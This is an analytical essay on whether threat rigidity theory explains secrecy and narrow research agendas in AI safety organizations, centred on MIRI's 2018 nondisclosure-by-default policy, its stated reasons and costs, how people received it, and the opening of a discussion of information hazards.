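# Secrecy, insularity and narrow research agendas in AI safety organizations: is threat rigidity the cause?

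## What is threat rigidity, and how could it be recognized in a research organization?

Threat rigidity is the tendency of individuals, groups and organizations under threat to process less information, centralize control and repeat familiar responses. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton named the idea and gave it its standard form in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981). Management researchers have since used it to study companies in decline and organizations in crisis. It may also explain some habits of AI safety organizations, whose staff believe that humanity is under threat.

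AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Alignment research, the technical part of that effort, aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was one of the first organizations to work on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the institute in 2000, and its leaders believe that AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep its research results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. It has since turned from technical research toward public campaigning.

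MIRI is the clearest case of a wider pattern. Some AI safety organizations have kept research private, hired from a small circle and staked much of their effort on a few ideas. A reader who knows the 1981 theory will see the resemblance at once, which is a reason for caution, because at least three other explanations would produce much the same picture:

- Information hazards. An information hazard is a risk of harm that arises from spreading true information, and an organization whose results might help someone build dangerous AI has a reason to withhold them, however calm its staff are.
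- Funding. A few donors with firm views, and sums that rise and fall, may settle whom an organization can hire and what it can study.
- The youth of the field. A new field has few trained people and few developed ideas, so any organization in it will look small, closely knit and narrow.

These can all operate together and alongside threat rigidity. A real hazard and a frightened leadership both push toward secrecy. A lost grant limits what an organization can do and may also frighten its leaders. Working out how much each contributes requires stating the theory precisely enough that evidence could disprove it.

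### The theory step by step

The sequence begins with a threat. *Changes in the Work Environment for Creativity During Downsizing* (Amabile and Conti, 1999) restates the definition of a threat as an external event or circumstance in which people perceive harm coming to their vital interests. Whether a company is under threat therefore depends on whether its managers expect such harm, not on whether the harm is actually coming.

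In 1981, Staw and colleagues proposed that a threat has two effects. The first is restriction of information: people consult fewer sources, consider fewer alternatives and communicate less. The second is constriction of control: decisions move to fewer and more senior people. Both push the organization back to its dominant response, the routine it has learned best. Staw and colleagues call this change in whole organizations a "mechanistic shift", and Amabile and Conti add conserving resources to its symptoms.

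Suppose a laboratory learns that a rival's method has overtaken its own. The director begins to approve every project personally, and the staff stop holding the seminar with outside speakers because nobody has time for it. Within a year, most of the staff are refining the technique the laboratory is known for, even though the rival has already beaten it. Each step seems sensible when someone takes it, and nobody intends the laboratory to become rigid.

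Staw and colleagues held that the same sequence appears in individuals, groups and organizations. They had no new data. Their argument drew on experiments on individuals under stress (mostly from the 1940s and 1950s), research on cohesion and conformity in groups, and studies of organizations in crisis and retrenchment. These literatures used overlapping but not identical notions of "threat" and "control", and Staw and colleagues conceded that this made their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked. It is reasonable to propose that organizations respond to threat as individuals do, but they did not demonstrate it.

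For groups, the prediction also depends on what members believe about the source of the threat and their chances of overcoming it. If they trace the threat to an outside source and think they can prevail, Staw and colleagues expected them to draw together, support their existing leaders, press one another toward uniformity and disregard divergent proposals. If members blame the group's own failings or do not expect to win, the theory predicts less cohesion, less secure leadership, more open dissent and looser control. People who invoke the theory seldom mention this second prediction, but it matters for an organization that fears an external catastrophe and doubts that anyone can prevent it. On the 1981 account, such an organization would not necessarily draw together.

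The same analysis discusses groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for bad decisions by close-knit groups whose members suppress their doubts. Janis largely blamed cohesion. Staw and colleagues observed that every case he used to build his account also involved an external threat, and they cited an experiment in which greater cohesion did not worsen decisions as he had predicted. Threat may therefore come first and produce cohesion as one of its effects. Critics of AI safety organizations can easily confuse threat rigidity with insularity, meaning reliance on a small, similar and mutually acquainted group for staff, ideas and criticism. Insularity can come from friendship and shared history without any threat.

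Staw and colleagues thought that whether the dominant response is a mistake depends on the kind of change the organization faces. When conditions shift by small steps, a response that worked before will probably work again, and falling back on it saves time and effort. When the change is radical, earlier learning no longer applies, and the familiar response makes the danger worse. In their view, rigidity can therefore raise an organization's chances of survival or of extinction, depending on the circumstances. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, a later review written with emergency managers in mind, reaches nearly the same conclusion: learned responses can be effective, but they often fail against a threat that is large, unforeseen and new. So finding that an organization behaved rigidly would not settle whether it behaved badly. The arrival of AI more capable than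 people would be an extremely radical change, so rigidity in AI safety organizations would be worrying if it were present.

Restriction of information, as Staw and colleagues described it, concerns what an organization takes in, considers and shares among its own people, whereas secrecy toward outsiders concerns what it lets out. A laboratory could publish nothing and still read widely, argue freely internally and consult critics under promises of confidentiality. Secrecy can contribute to restriction, because outsiders cannot correct work they never see and rules against disclosure sometimes keep information from colleagues as well. But a policy of not publishing is at most indirect evidence of restriction.

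### What later research found

Amabile and Conti came close to observing a research organization under threat from beginning to end. In January 1993, they surveyed employees of an American electronics company with a workforce of more than 30,000. About four months later, the chairman announced that the company would have to cut 12 to 15 percent of its staff because of disappointing profits and a radical shift in its main market. Amabile and Conti surveyed employees again in July 1994, when the cuts had reached about 60 percent of their target; in December 1994, as the cuts ended; and in May 1995. They questioned a different random sample each time, and 754 people took part in all.

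Employees' average rating of how creative their work was, on a four-point scale, fell from 2.73 before the announcement to 2.35 in the middle of the cuts. By May 1995 it had recovered only to 2.54, although ratings of productivity had almost recovered. Amabile and Conti also obtained a measure that did not rely on opinion, the number of invention disclosures, which are internal reports in which staff describe new inventions. Between the year the cuts began and the year they ended, disclosures fell by 24 percent and the number of employees fell by 15 percent, so disclosures per employee fell by about a tenth. The researchers called these figures only suggestive because the company could supply them for just two years.

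The working environment deteriorated in ways that Staw and colleagues would have expected. Scores fell for freedom, support within work groups and the organization's encouragement of new ideas, and rose for obstacles such as internal politics and attachment to the status quo. When Amabile and Conti controlled for these features of the environment, the downsizing measures no longer predicted creativity. Expecting further cuts predicted a poor environment much better than having lived through cuts. This finding comes from one company, but it may be relevant to organizations whose feared event lies entirely in the future.

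This is still modest support for the theory. The study covered one company and found associations that the researchers did not claim were causal. Its three measures of downsizing together accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in creativity ratings. The study also did not test the mechanism, and it did not record who made the decisions or how many alternatives they considered. The researchers listed predictions for others to test, such as that centralized control should lower people's sense of freedom and restricted information should lower their sense of encouragement.

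Clark Gilbert's 2005 study of newspapers facing the internet, *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia*, distinguishes resource rigidity, a failure to change where the money goes, from routine rigidity, a failure to change how the organization works with that money. Gilbert found that a strong sense of threat reduced resource rigidity but increased routine rigidity. Publishers who took the danger seriously put money into digital ventures, then ran them the way they ran their print newspapers. A new budget line is therefore weak evidence of flexibility. An AI safety organization might respond to alarm by funding an entirely new program and still choose its problems, judge its results and recruit its staff exactly as before.

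*How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms' R&D Dynamism* (2025) also examines research departments, in this case at publicly listed American manufacturers. The threat was that employees would leave and take valuable knowledge to competitors. Under the legal doctrine of inevitable disclosure, a court can stop someone from taking a job with a competitor on the ground that they could not help using their old employer's secrets there. Courts in fourteen states rejected the doctrine at different times, so firms in those states lost a protection that firms elsewhere kept. Comparing the two groups comes closer to an experiment than most work on this subject. Firms exposed to the threat became less dynamic in their research and development. The effect was stronger where competition was fierce, and weaker in firms that were better at absorbing outside knowledge or had financial slack, meaning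 more money than they needed to survive.

Experiments on small teams have supported the theory less. Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, tested constriction of control on 78 trainees at a United States Navy technical school. Each trainee believed that he was working with a partner he saw on a screen, but the partner was a recording. The same man was introduced to some trainees as a lieutenant and to others as an ordinary seaman, which made the trainee either the junior or the senior member of the pair. The task was to judge which of two checkerboard patterns contained more white, over 25 slides with no detectable right answer. The trainee chose, saw his partner's choice, which usually differed from his own, and then made a final decision. In half of the conditions, the trainee was also threatened with tear gas during the task, though none was released, and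 was told that only his own final answers would count for the team.

Both senior and junior members became more willing to listen when they expected the gas. Senior members kept their own answer in 60 percent of disagreements, down from 73 percent without the threat, and junior members did so in 41 percent, down from 57 percent. If threat concentrates control at the top, senior members should have held to their own judgment more firmly.

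Subordinates did defer more under stress, as Staw and colleagues predicted, but their prediction that leaders stop listening failed. Driskell and Salas connect the subordinates' deference with a flight-simulator study in which captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during the landing approach, and a quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer did not take over. The stakes in their own experiment were also much lower than in a research organization. Trainees spent part of an afternoon on a checkerboard puzzle with no right answer and gave up nothing they cared about by yielding, whereas an institute can have a budget, a reputation and ten years of work on one approach at stake.

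Recent work on individuals points in a similar direction. For *Complex Decision-Making Under Threat*, Laycock (2025) built a virtual world in which danger was part of the decision, whereas earlier experiments had often used it as a distraction. People under threat did worse, but they were less likely to stick with the same choice and chased short-term rewards more, which is nearly the opposite of falling back on habit. In another experiment, in which the best option changed over time, threatened participants adjusted faster to feedback and also relied more on their current beliefs. Laycock interprets the results as evidence against threat rigidity. The heavier reliance on current beliefs fits the theory better than Laycock suggests, though the overall pattern looks more like jumpiness than rigidity.

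The evidence is best, then, for companies whose income or knowledge is threatened, and much weaker for the idea that threatened people in general stop listening and repeat themselves. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than four decades of this literature for the *Journal of Management*. They complained that many who use the theory neglect its assumptions and core arguments, and that it has developed little despite its popularity. They asked researchers to establish which kinds of threat produce rigid responses, under what conditions, and how the effects unfold over time. The neglect is easy to understand, because "they were scared, so they closed up" is a satisfying story about almost any organization. But that story leaves out the belief that one can prevail, the difference between gradual and radical change, and the need to show that the behavior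 is in fact the old routine.

No published study appears to apply threat rigidity theory to AI safety organizations, although one would be easy to miss in a literature spread over so many disciplines. Applying the theory to them requires reasoning by analogy from studies of electronics firms, newspapers and navy trainees.

### Whose threat?

The analogy is weakest in the kind of threat involved. In nearly all of this research, the threat falls on the organization or person responding to it, such as a company that may shrink or a trainee who may breathe tear gas. An AI safety organization faces two very different threats. Like any nonprofit, it may lose its donors, its best people and its reputation, but its staff may also believe that AI will kill everyone within their lifetimes.

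That belief appears to meet the definition, since staying alive is a vital interest. But the catastrophe differs from a falling share price in ways that might change the response. It has no fixed date and gives no daily feedback. It would harm the organization's employees no more than anyone else. The organization also exists to prevent it. MIRI would consider news that AI is advancing faster than expected terrible for humanity, but that news may strengthen MIRI by bringing it attention, recruits and donations.

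One hypothesis is that fear for its own survival makes an organization narrower. If so, secrecy and retreat should follow money troubles, departures or public embarrassment. A second is that fear for humanity makes it narrower, in which case secrecy should follow changes in how soon and how likely staff think the catastrophe is. Research on companies supports the first hypothesis. There is almost no direct evidence for or against the second, which is the one people usually have in mind when they suggest that fear has made AI safety organizations rigid.

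### Six tests

An organization's history can provide evidence for or against the theory on six points, whichever threat is considered. Each point compares what threat rigidity predicts with a finding that would count against it.

| Test | Question | Fits threat rigidity | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Does narrowing follow rising alarm? | Alarm rises first, then openness or the range of research shrinks | The organization was just as closed before the alarm |
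| Direction | Familiar routine or new attempt? | A return to the best-learned method | A move into work the staff have little practice in |
| Control | Fewer deciders? | Decisions pass to fewer and more senior people | As many people decide as before, or more |
| Selectivity | Does secrecy track the danger of the information? | Harmless and dangerous results stay private alike | Only results with a plausible route to harm stay private |
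| Slack | Less money or more? | Narrowing comes when money and time run short | Narrowing comes in years of plenty |
| Comparison | Do others with the same fear act alike? | Equally alarmed organizations also close up | Equally alarmed organizations publish and recruit widely |

Most of these are harder to apply than they look. To check timing, researchers need to date the alarm independently of the secrecy, using forecasts or statements made at the time. Inferring the alarm from the secrecy and then using it to explain the secrecy would be circular. It also helps to know what else changed in the same months, because new funding or a new research director can arrive at the same time as new alarm.

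Direction is central to the theory because the sequence is supposed to end in the dominant response, the organization's best-learned routine. That routine is hard to identify in advance. MIRI has published mathematics, but its founder also made his name by writing for the general public, so a turn to public campaigning could be either a new attempt or a return to an old strength. Someone who decides which it is only after seeing the outcome can make either answer fit. Gilbert's newspapers also suggest that the subject of the work may change while the way of working stays the same.

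A small nonprofit always has few people in charge, so evidence that control has tightened has to be a change in their number or seniority. People can also disagree about who counts as "senior". *The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams* (Xue, 2022) describes an experiment with three-person teams designed around this ambiguity, since power in a crisis might shift to the formal leader or to the member with the most expertise. In a research institute whose founder is also its best-known thinker, these are the same person. Growing deference to the founder could then reflect either fear or a reasonable judgment about who knows most.

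Of everything on the list, selectivity best separates threat rigidity from concern about information hazards, because that concern is a reason to hide only the hazardous results. Slack bears mainly on the survival version of the theory. If an organization becomes more closed while donations are growing, fear for its own existence is a poor explanation, though fear for humanity remains possible. An agenda can also narrow without any fear if a donor funds one line of work but not another, so the terms of the grants matter as well as the total.

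Comparing organizations is the main way to check whether the field's youth explains their behavior. If organizations of about the same age that fear catastrophe much less are just as small and closely knit, youth is enough to explain those traits. If equally frightened organizations behave quite differently, fear alone cannot explain the behavior, and the next step is to find what distinguishes the ones that closed themselves off. There are few organizations to compare, and they share staff, donors and ideas, so even a clear difference between two of them is weak evidence.

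### Why secrecy alone proves little

A short calculation with invented numbers shows why the tests matter more than the general resemblance. Suppose that threat rigidity and concern about information hazards are the only two possible explanations, and that we give each a probability of 50 percent before looking at the record. We then learn that the organization keeps its research secret. An organization with threat rigidity would do this with a probability of, say, 80 percent, and one worried about information hazards with a probability of 90 percent.

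The rule for updating, Bayes' theorem, is to multiply each starting probability by the probability of the evidence under that explanation and then to rescale the results so that they add up to one:

- Threat rigidity: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40
- Information hazard: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
- Threat rigidity after rescaling: 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.45) = 0.47

Finding secrecy lowers the probability of threat rigidity only from 50 percent to 47, even though secrecy looked like the most striking fact about the organization. Both explanations predict secrecy, so it cannot decide between them. The probability falls at all only because secrecy is slightly more typical of the rival explanation.

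Now suppose the organization also keeps secret results that could not help anyone build anything dangerous. Among secretive organizations, let the probability of this be 0.7 under threat rigidity and 0.2 under concern about hazards. The products become 0.40 × 0.7 = 0.28 for threat rigidity and 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09 for concern about hazards, so the probability of threat rigidity rises to 0.28 ÷ (0.28 + 0.09), or 76 percent. This detail about what is withheld changes the probability far more than the secrecy itself did.

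The calculation ignores the possibility that both explanations are true, and its result depends on the starting probability. Someone who began by giving threat rigidity 20 percent would finish at 44 percent. The 0.2 needs the most justification, because it rests on the assumption that people who worry about hazards can tell harmless results from dangerous ones and will take the trouble to sort them. If they believe that an idea's danger shows only later, or that sorting would take up time they want for research, they will hold back harmless results too, even without fear. Replacing 0.2 with 0.5 gives threat rigidity a final probability of 55 percent, not far from where it started.

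## What did MIRI's 2018 nondisclosure policy change, and why was it adopted?

On November 22, 2018, MIRI announced that most of its research results would now stay internal unless there was an explicit decision to release them. Nate Soares (2018), then the institute's executive director, called such research "nondisclosed-by-default" in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. The policy reversed the usual practice among scientists, most of whom publish a finding unless they have a reason to hold it back.

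MIRI would usually release a finding only if it expected publication to bring a specific safety benefit. It could also share a finding with a chosen audience, such as another safety group that kept its own work closed. Soares did not specify who would make these decisions, so his announcement doesn't show whether control had passed to fewer or more senior people.

The policy mainly concerned a set of software-heavy research directions that MIRI had begun in 2017. Soares outlined them but declined to give technical details. Today's neural networks learn by gradient descent, in which a computer makes many small adjustments that improve the network's score on some task. The resulting network can work well without anyone understanding how. MIRI hoped to find a different foundation for AI that people could understand and direct from the start. Its staff tested ideas by building software, much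 of it in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic.

MIRI continued to publish some research, including part of Agent Foundations, its older mathematical work on how to describe a reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about. Four days after announcing the policy, MIRI (2018) published a fundraising appeal that pointed readers to both the policy and *Embedded Agency*, a new exposition of Agent Foundations. *2020 updates and strategy* (MIRI, 2020) listed many more public writings, including work on Cartesian frames, Scott Garrabrant's model of agents whose boundary with their surroundings is not fixed in advance, and infra-Bayesianism, a framework by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel for reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses under consideration. Evan Hubinger had also published a survey of eleven proposals for building safe AI. But by then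 most of MIRI's research outside the 2017 program was nondisclosed by default too, and MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

### Five reasons for secrecy

Soares summarized MIRI's case in five points, and only two of them concern the danger of publishing.

The first reason he gave was urgency. MIRI wanted to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some equally permanent disaster, before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Explaining results to outsiders took time away from research.

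Soares also thought outsiders would gain little from seeing the work. MIRI was aiming at deconfusion, its word for making a topic clear enough to think about without talking nonsense. He compared MIRI's ideas at that stage to Michael Faraday's laboratory notebooks, which recorded his discoveries about electromagnetism over hundreds of pages. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed those discoveries in a few equations, and most scientists could safely wait for the equations. Even a finished result such as logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, had no practical use for machine-learning researchers. Soares kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and deeply misunderstood their purpose.

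Soares also thought secrecy could help researchers focus, because they could develop their intuitions without having to justify them to a wide audience. He argued that early scientific work has often come from solitary or isolated people, and that many startup founders find it useful to work in secret. He did not consider better focus a major reason by itself.

The two remaining reasons involve capabilities research, work that makes AI systems more powerful. Soares worried that publishing alignment results could speed up this work, and he used two pieces of mathematics to explain why. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers. It keeps rounding errors within known limits but doesn't make calculations faster, so its discoverer could publish it without speeding up AI. Probability theory cannot recognize a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central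 to the discovery of machine learning. Soares thought that a successful theory of alignment might resemble either one. Nobody could tell which in advance, because the ideas that follow from an insight may take five or ten years to appear. He concluded that MIRI should be slow to release its results and that some delays might be very long.

The last reason depends on a claim about psychology. According to Soares, many MIRI researchers had been flinching away from ideas that might eventually help someone build more powerful AI, rather than making the effort to check whether they would. The researchers were therefore avoiding a wide area that might contain most of the insights MIRI was looking for. If the decision to publish comes later, researchers can develop an idea and discuss it with colleagues before considering whether it is dangerous to release. Soares thought this helped MIRI even when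 the worry turned out to be silly.

MIRI had tried nondisclosure in closed rooms and at closed retreats, where everyone understood that nothing would get out without a long, irritating procedure and everybody's active support. Researchers reported that they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely. Soares called this an empirical observation, but it rests on the researchers' own reports, including his. He gave no figures, no examples of ideas that arose only behind closed doors and no comparison with open retreats of the same length. In 2020, MIRI observed that small research retreats often led to unusually productive conversations, and supposed that much of their energy came from being new and short. Some of the benefits researchers attributed to secrecy may therefore have come from being on a retreat.

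Soares's claim fits threat rigidity poorly, even if it is true. He described people who considered fewer ideas and hesitated to share them because they were worried, which resembles the restriction of information that the theory predicts. But he was describing MIRI before the policy, and he offered secrecy as the remedy. If he was right, keeping research from outsiders led MIRI's researchers to consider more ideas, unless limits on what they could tell one another narrowed their thinking again.

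These reasons also make selectivity harder to use as a test. MIRI said from the start that it would hold back harmless results as well as dangerous ones, because preparing results for outsiders takes time and the danger of an idea may become clear only years later. Soares mentioned, for example, having solved the original version of a problem from MIRI's published agenda. In a footnote, he promised a paper soon, "or, at least, eventually", since he was no longer putting much time into papers. That delay seems to reflect priorities rather than fear or danger. Later evidence that MIRI kept harmless results private would therefore support threat rigidity less than the same evidence about an organization that claimed to hide only dangerous results.

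### The costs MIRI conceded

Soares expected the policy to have substantial costs, and he listed them:

- Recruiting. MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and to evaluate them, because it would have fewer chances to try out working with people.
- Collaboration. Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without MIRI's insights.
- Feedback. Visitors, remote scholars and other scientists would see less of the work and so have less to contribute.
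- Funding. Donors would find it harder to tell whether the research was worth supporting.
- Overhead. Keeping secrets takes administrative effort and has social costs.

MIRI intended to work hard on recruiting. With the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, it ran workshops on AI risk for computer scientists, and in the summer of 2018 it hosted 30 fellows and six interns. Soares was not very worried about slowing research elsewhere, although he regretted losing collaboration with the few outsiders who shared MIRI's interests. He expected the policy's other drawbacks to take full effect. He also acknowledged that the longer MIRI waited to release its work, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely they were to waste effort rediscovering it.

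The loss of feedback matters most for threat rigidity theory. Staw and colleagues counted consulting fewer sources as a restriction of information, and MIRI knowingly accepted something close to that. A deliberate tradeoff is not evidence that threat caused the restriction, but the effects on the research could be much the same, since an error that an outside expert would have caught remains whether researchers lost touch with the expert out of fear or by choice.

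According to Soares, these costs kept MIRI from adopting the policy for most of its research years earlier. An explanation of why MIRI adopted it in 2018 therefore has to include what changed.

### Did alarm come before secrecy?

Part of Soares's account fits the order of events that threat rigidity predicts. He wrote that "haste is essential" and that many at MIRI were "somewhat alarmed" by the speed of recent progress in machine learning. He considered AGI a likely cause of existential catastrophe. On this reading, MIRI adopted the policy soon after people there became more afraid.

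But Soares also named two developments that had reduced the drawbacks of secrecy. The first was that money, though still a constraint, had become less of one. The second was the growth of outreach since the period before a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, where AI researchers met people concerned about long-term risks. By 2018 he believed that outreach, influence and field-building accounted for most research activity motivated by AGI safety, so MIRI could leave that work to others and concentrate on technical problems. An organization might therefore have adopted the policy at this point even if its fear had not changed at all.

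MIRI's finances strengthen this second reading. In its *2018 in review* (2019), MIRI recalled its goal to "grow big and grow fast", with a target of ten new research staff by the end of 2019. Its November 2018 appeal projected a budget of $4.4 million to $5.5 million, more than twice the roughly $1.9 million it spent in 2017. An organization that feared for its survival would be more likely to save money and stop hiring. MIRI was expanding, and the review noted that its new research required skills much easier to hire for.

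Alarm over machine learning made AGI seem closer, which strengthened the argument for secrecy from hurry but weakened the argument from information hazards. Soares accepted that if AGI was very close, existing methods would probably reach it without MIRI's help, and a leaked insight would make less difference. But he reported considerable disagreement within MIRI about timing, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near. If fear of imminent AGI produced the policy, then either hurry was probably the main reason, or the fear influenced MIRI in a way that the stated reasons do not capture.

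MIRI's caution also predates the announcement. Soares quoted Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, who recalled that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it in 2016. MIRI had done something similar before publishing timeless decision theory, an earlier account of rational choice. The 2018 policy changed this check before publication into a presumption against publication.

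The timing counts against the version of threat rigidity in which MIRI feared for its own existence. But it does not show whether MIRI acted out of fear for humanity or made a calculated choice, because its alarm, income, outreach and research program had all changed within a few years. The sentence about haste does not settle this either, because people can be alarmed and still weigh tradeoffs sensibly.

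A public statement can't settle the motive either. It shows only which reasons an organization's leaders were willing to defend and which costs they would admit. The admissions have some credibility here because they could have hurt MIRI's recruiting, in a post that also asked software engineers to apply for jobs. But several staff contributed to the text, and Soares cautioned that he was conveying what he believed and not necessarily why he believed it. Even sincere reasons would not rule out threat rigidity, since people who become rigid usually have reasons that seem good to them. The list of costs shows that someone at MIRI had considered the case against the policy, but not whether they did so before the decision or while writing the announcement. Drafts, minutes or dated disagreements among the staff would be better evidence, but none appear to be public.

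### How people received it

Six days after the announcement, the news site Axios published *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), which contrasted the policy with the routine practice of posting AI papers in a free online repository before peer review. Axios had already reported on researchers' doubts about how open to be with potentially dangerous work, and it called MIRI's decision "the most extreme reaction we've seen yet."

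Readers of LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded, were more sympathetic. A link post there by MIRI's Rob Bensinger, *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018), drew twelve comments from eight people. Ben Pace, who wrote four of the comments, considered the policy very bad for outreach and for building a field, but sensible for an institute that cared only about research progress. He found the argument from focus particularly persuasive, and quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who credited three years of working alone with giving him confidence in his own judgment. Another commenter, Davidmanheim, recognized the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid discussing defenses in public in case they give attackers ideas. He agreed that having to separate what one thinks about from what one discusses is a real burden.

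The objections were mostly practical. Donald Hobson pointed out that future researchers were probably not yet in the field and would need MIRI's writings to learn the subject and find out whether they were suited to it. He suggested that MIRI post rough notes once it was confident they were safe, which would take less time than writing formal papers. TurnTrout, who was preparing a dissertation on AI systems with limited aims, thought the policy might be beneficial but dreaded rediscovering what MIRI already knew.

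John_Maxwell offered a partial argument for separate work. Engineers at NASA sometimes have three teams write the same software independently, on the theory that the teams are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same place. Independent groups of alignment researchers might likewise have different blind spots. The benefit comes when people compare or combine the results, however. A policy that delays release also delays this step, and Maxwell doubted that researchers would easily set aside their egos to do it.

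None of the eight suggested that fear had distorted MIRI's judgment. This is weak evidence either way, because a forum founded by Yudkowsky attracts people who already take his concerns seriously, and people who share a fear are poorly placed to notice its effects on others.

### Was the policy ever withdrawn?

MIRI does not appear to have announced an end to the policy. It was still in force in December 2020, although the institute allowed exceptions. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, a new researcher reported agreeing with MIRI that the agenda in the post was "a reasonable exception" to the rule. One reply interpreted the policy to mean that a program should be public, without much bureaucracy, if everyone involved thinks it obviously should be. On this interpretation, the policy protects researchers who are uneasy about publishing without restricting those who aren't. That is looser than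 Soares's 2018 wording, which required those who wanted to release research to justify doing so.

MIRI gradually stopped most of the research that the policy had covered. It scaled back the 2017 program in 2020 and later turned to policy work and public communication, which would be pointless if kept secret. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) reported that MIRI had eliminated its Agent Foundations team as part of this change. MIRI's greater visibility since then is therefore poor evidence that its leaders changed their minds about publishing alignment research.

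MIRI has disclosed little about its 2017 program, and no technical account of it appears to be public. In 2020, Soares wrote for MIRI that the undisclosed work he had been most excited about sought practical foundations for alignable AI that didn't rely on methods like gradient descent. The 2018 announcement had already described that aim, but Soares added that the project had "largely failed". Edward Kmett, a Haskell developer who joined MIRI in 2018, said only that his work involved looking for obstacles he could remove in the surrounding research.

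This continued silence is consistent with every explanation. Ideas from a failed attempt at alignment might still help someone build more powerful AI, so researchers could still worry about hazards after the project ends. Writing up a failure also takes time that researchers may prefer to spend on something new, and organizations under any kind of pressure seldom like to publicize their failures.

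Some of the drawbacks Soares predicted were still apparent seven years later. In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* (2025), a reader asked for a list of outputs and budgets over several years. The reader thought withholding research might be reasonable for an institute that relies on large private donors, but was a poor way to raise money from the public. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI had adopted its closed stance because it feared speeding up the arrival of superintelligent AI, but that people were giving this fear slightly too much weight. The employee said MIRI published no exhaustive lists because it wanted the freedom to try unusual projects without justifying each one, not because of this fear, and that it accepted that some donors would go elsewhere. This was a personal opinion, and it reduces the five reasons given in 2018 to one, information hazards. But it suggests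 that part of MIRI's reticence came from a dislike of having to account for itself, which neither threat rigidity nor information hazards would explain.

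## How strong is the information-hazard case for keeping alignment research private?

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) uses the term for risks from true information that has spread or might spread, and lists many kinds. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard can arise from a general idea without details. For example, a capable developer who hears that fission could power a bomb has only the engineering left to work out. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a dangerous possibility that was already public but that few people had noticed. A development hazard arises when progress in a field gives people abilities that later do harm, even if nobody intended it.

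MIRI worried mainly about ideas and where they might lead. An idea is harder to keep secret than a file, because a researcher can reveal it in a sentence.

Bostrom thought information hazards were everywhere, and that the best response was often to carry on as though they did not exist, because information does so much good. Showing that alignment research carries some hazard is therefore not enough to justify keeping it private. The full argument needs four premises:

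- An insight into alignment may speed up capabilities research.
- Nobody can tell in advance which insights will do so.
- Nobody can undo a release.
- Withholding a good result costs less than releasing a bad one.

### Does alignment research speed up capabilities?

Soares's two analogies imply different policies. If MIRI's results were like interval arithmetic, Soares thought MIRI should eventually spread them as widely as possible so that capabilities researchers would adopt them. If they were like probability theory, he was much less sure that spreading them would do good. He also noted that an engineer can build an image classifier without thinking much about probability, so a theory's contribution to engineering may not be visible in engineers' daily work.

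Both analogies concern what engineers might learn from an idea. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the possibility that the difficulty of alignment is itself holding capabilities back, because people cannot make much use of an AI system they cannot control. If so, solving alignment would speed up AI development even if the solution taught engineers nothing about making systems smarter. This is a problem for Soares's safe example, interval arithmetic, which makes calculations more trustworthy. A method that did only the same for AI could still hasten development by making companies willing to rely on AI.

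The usual example of alignment work advancing capabilities is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and their preferences guide its further training. Researchers concerned about alignment helped develop the method, and companies used it to turn raw language models into chatbots. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a researcher's blog post, lists enabling product launches as one way the two kinds of work overlap. How much the method sped up capabilities remains a matter of opinion, because we can't observe how the past decade would have gone without it.

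Systematic evidence is thin, and some of it is easy to misread. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general ability and with the computing power used in training. This correlation doesn't show that safety research made the models more capable.

In 2026, Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that AI agents acting as researchers had found training methods that improved models' scores on safety benchmarks while preserving their capabilities. The best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. This is evidence that one kind of alignment research can leave a model's abilities roughly unchanged, though it doesn't show whether a better-behaved model attracts more customers and so more investment.

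Economic models have had to rely on assumptions about how much safety research advances capabilities. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) examines how developers should divide computing power between safety and other uses. Its main scenario has no such spillover, and a variant adds one with a strength of 0.2. That value is an assumption used to test how sensitive the conclusions are, not a measurement.

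Many alignment researchers accept some risk that their work will advance AI capabilities. In a survey described in *The case for a negative alignment tax*, about 70 percent of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that has some chance of advancing capabilities. The respondents had a stake in the answer, since agreeing might have meant giving up their own projects. The question was also about doing the research, and someone could favor doing it and still want to keep some results private.

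Publication could also do harm without speeding up AI development. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) concludes that giving developers more precise control over AI may also help malicious people, depending on the technique. *Position* (2026) raises a similar concern about censors using alignment methods, but opposes halting alignment research because badly aligned systems already hurt people and could do far more damage as they gain autonomy.

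The premise is therefore plausible for work on the models companies now build and sell, but weaker for MIRI's mathematics, which machine-learning researchers were not using.

### Can anyone tell which insights are dangerous?

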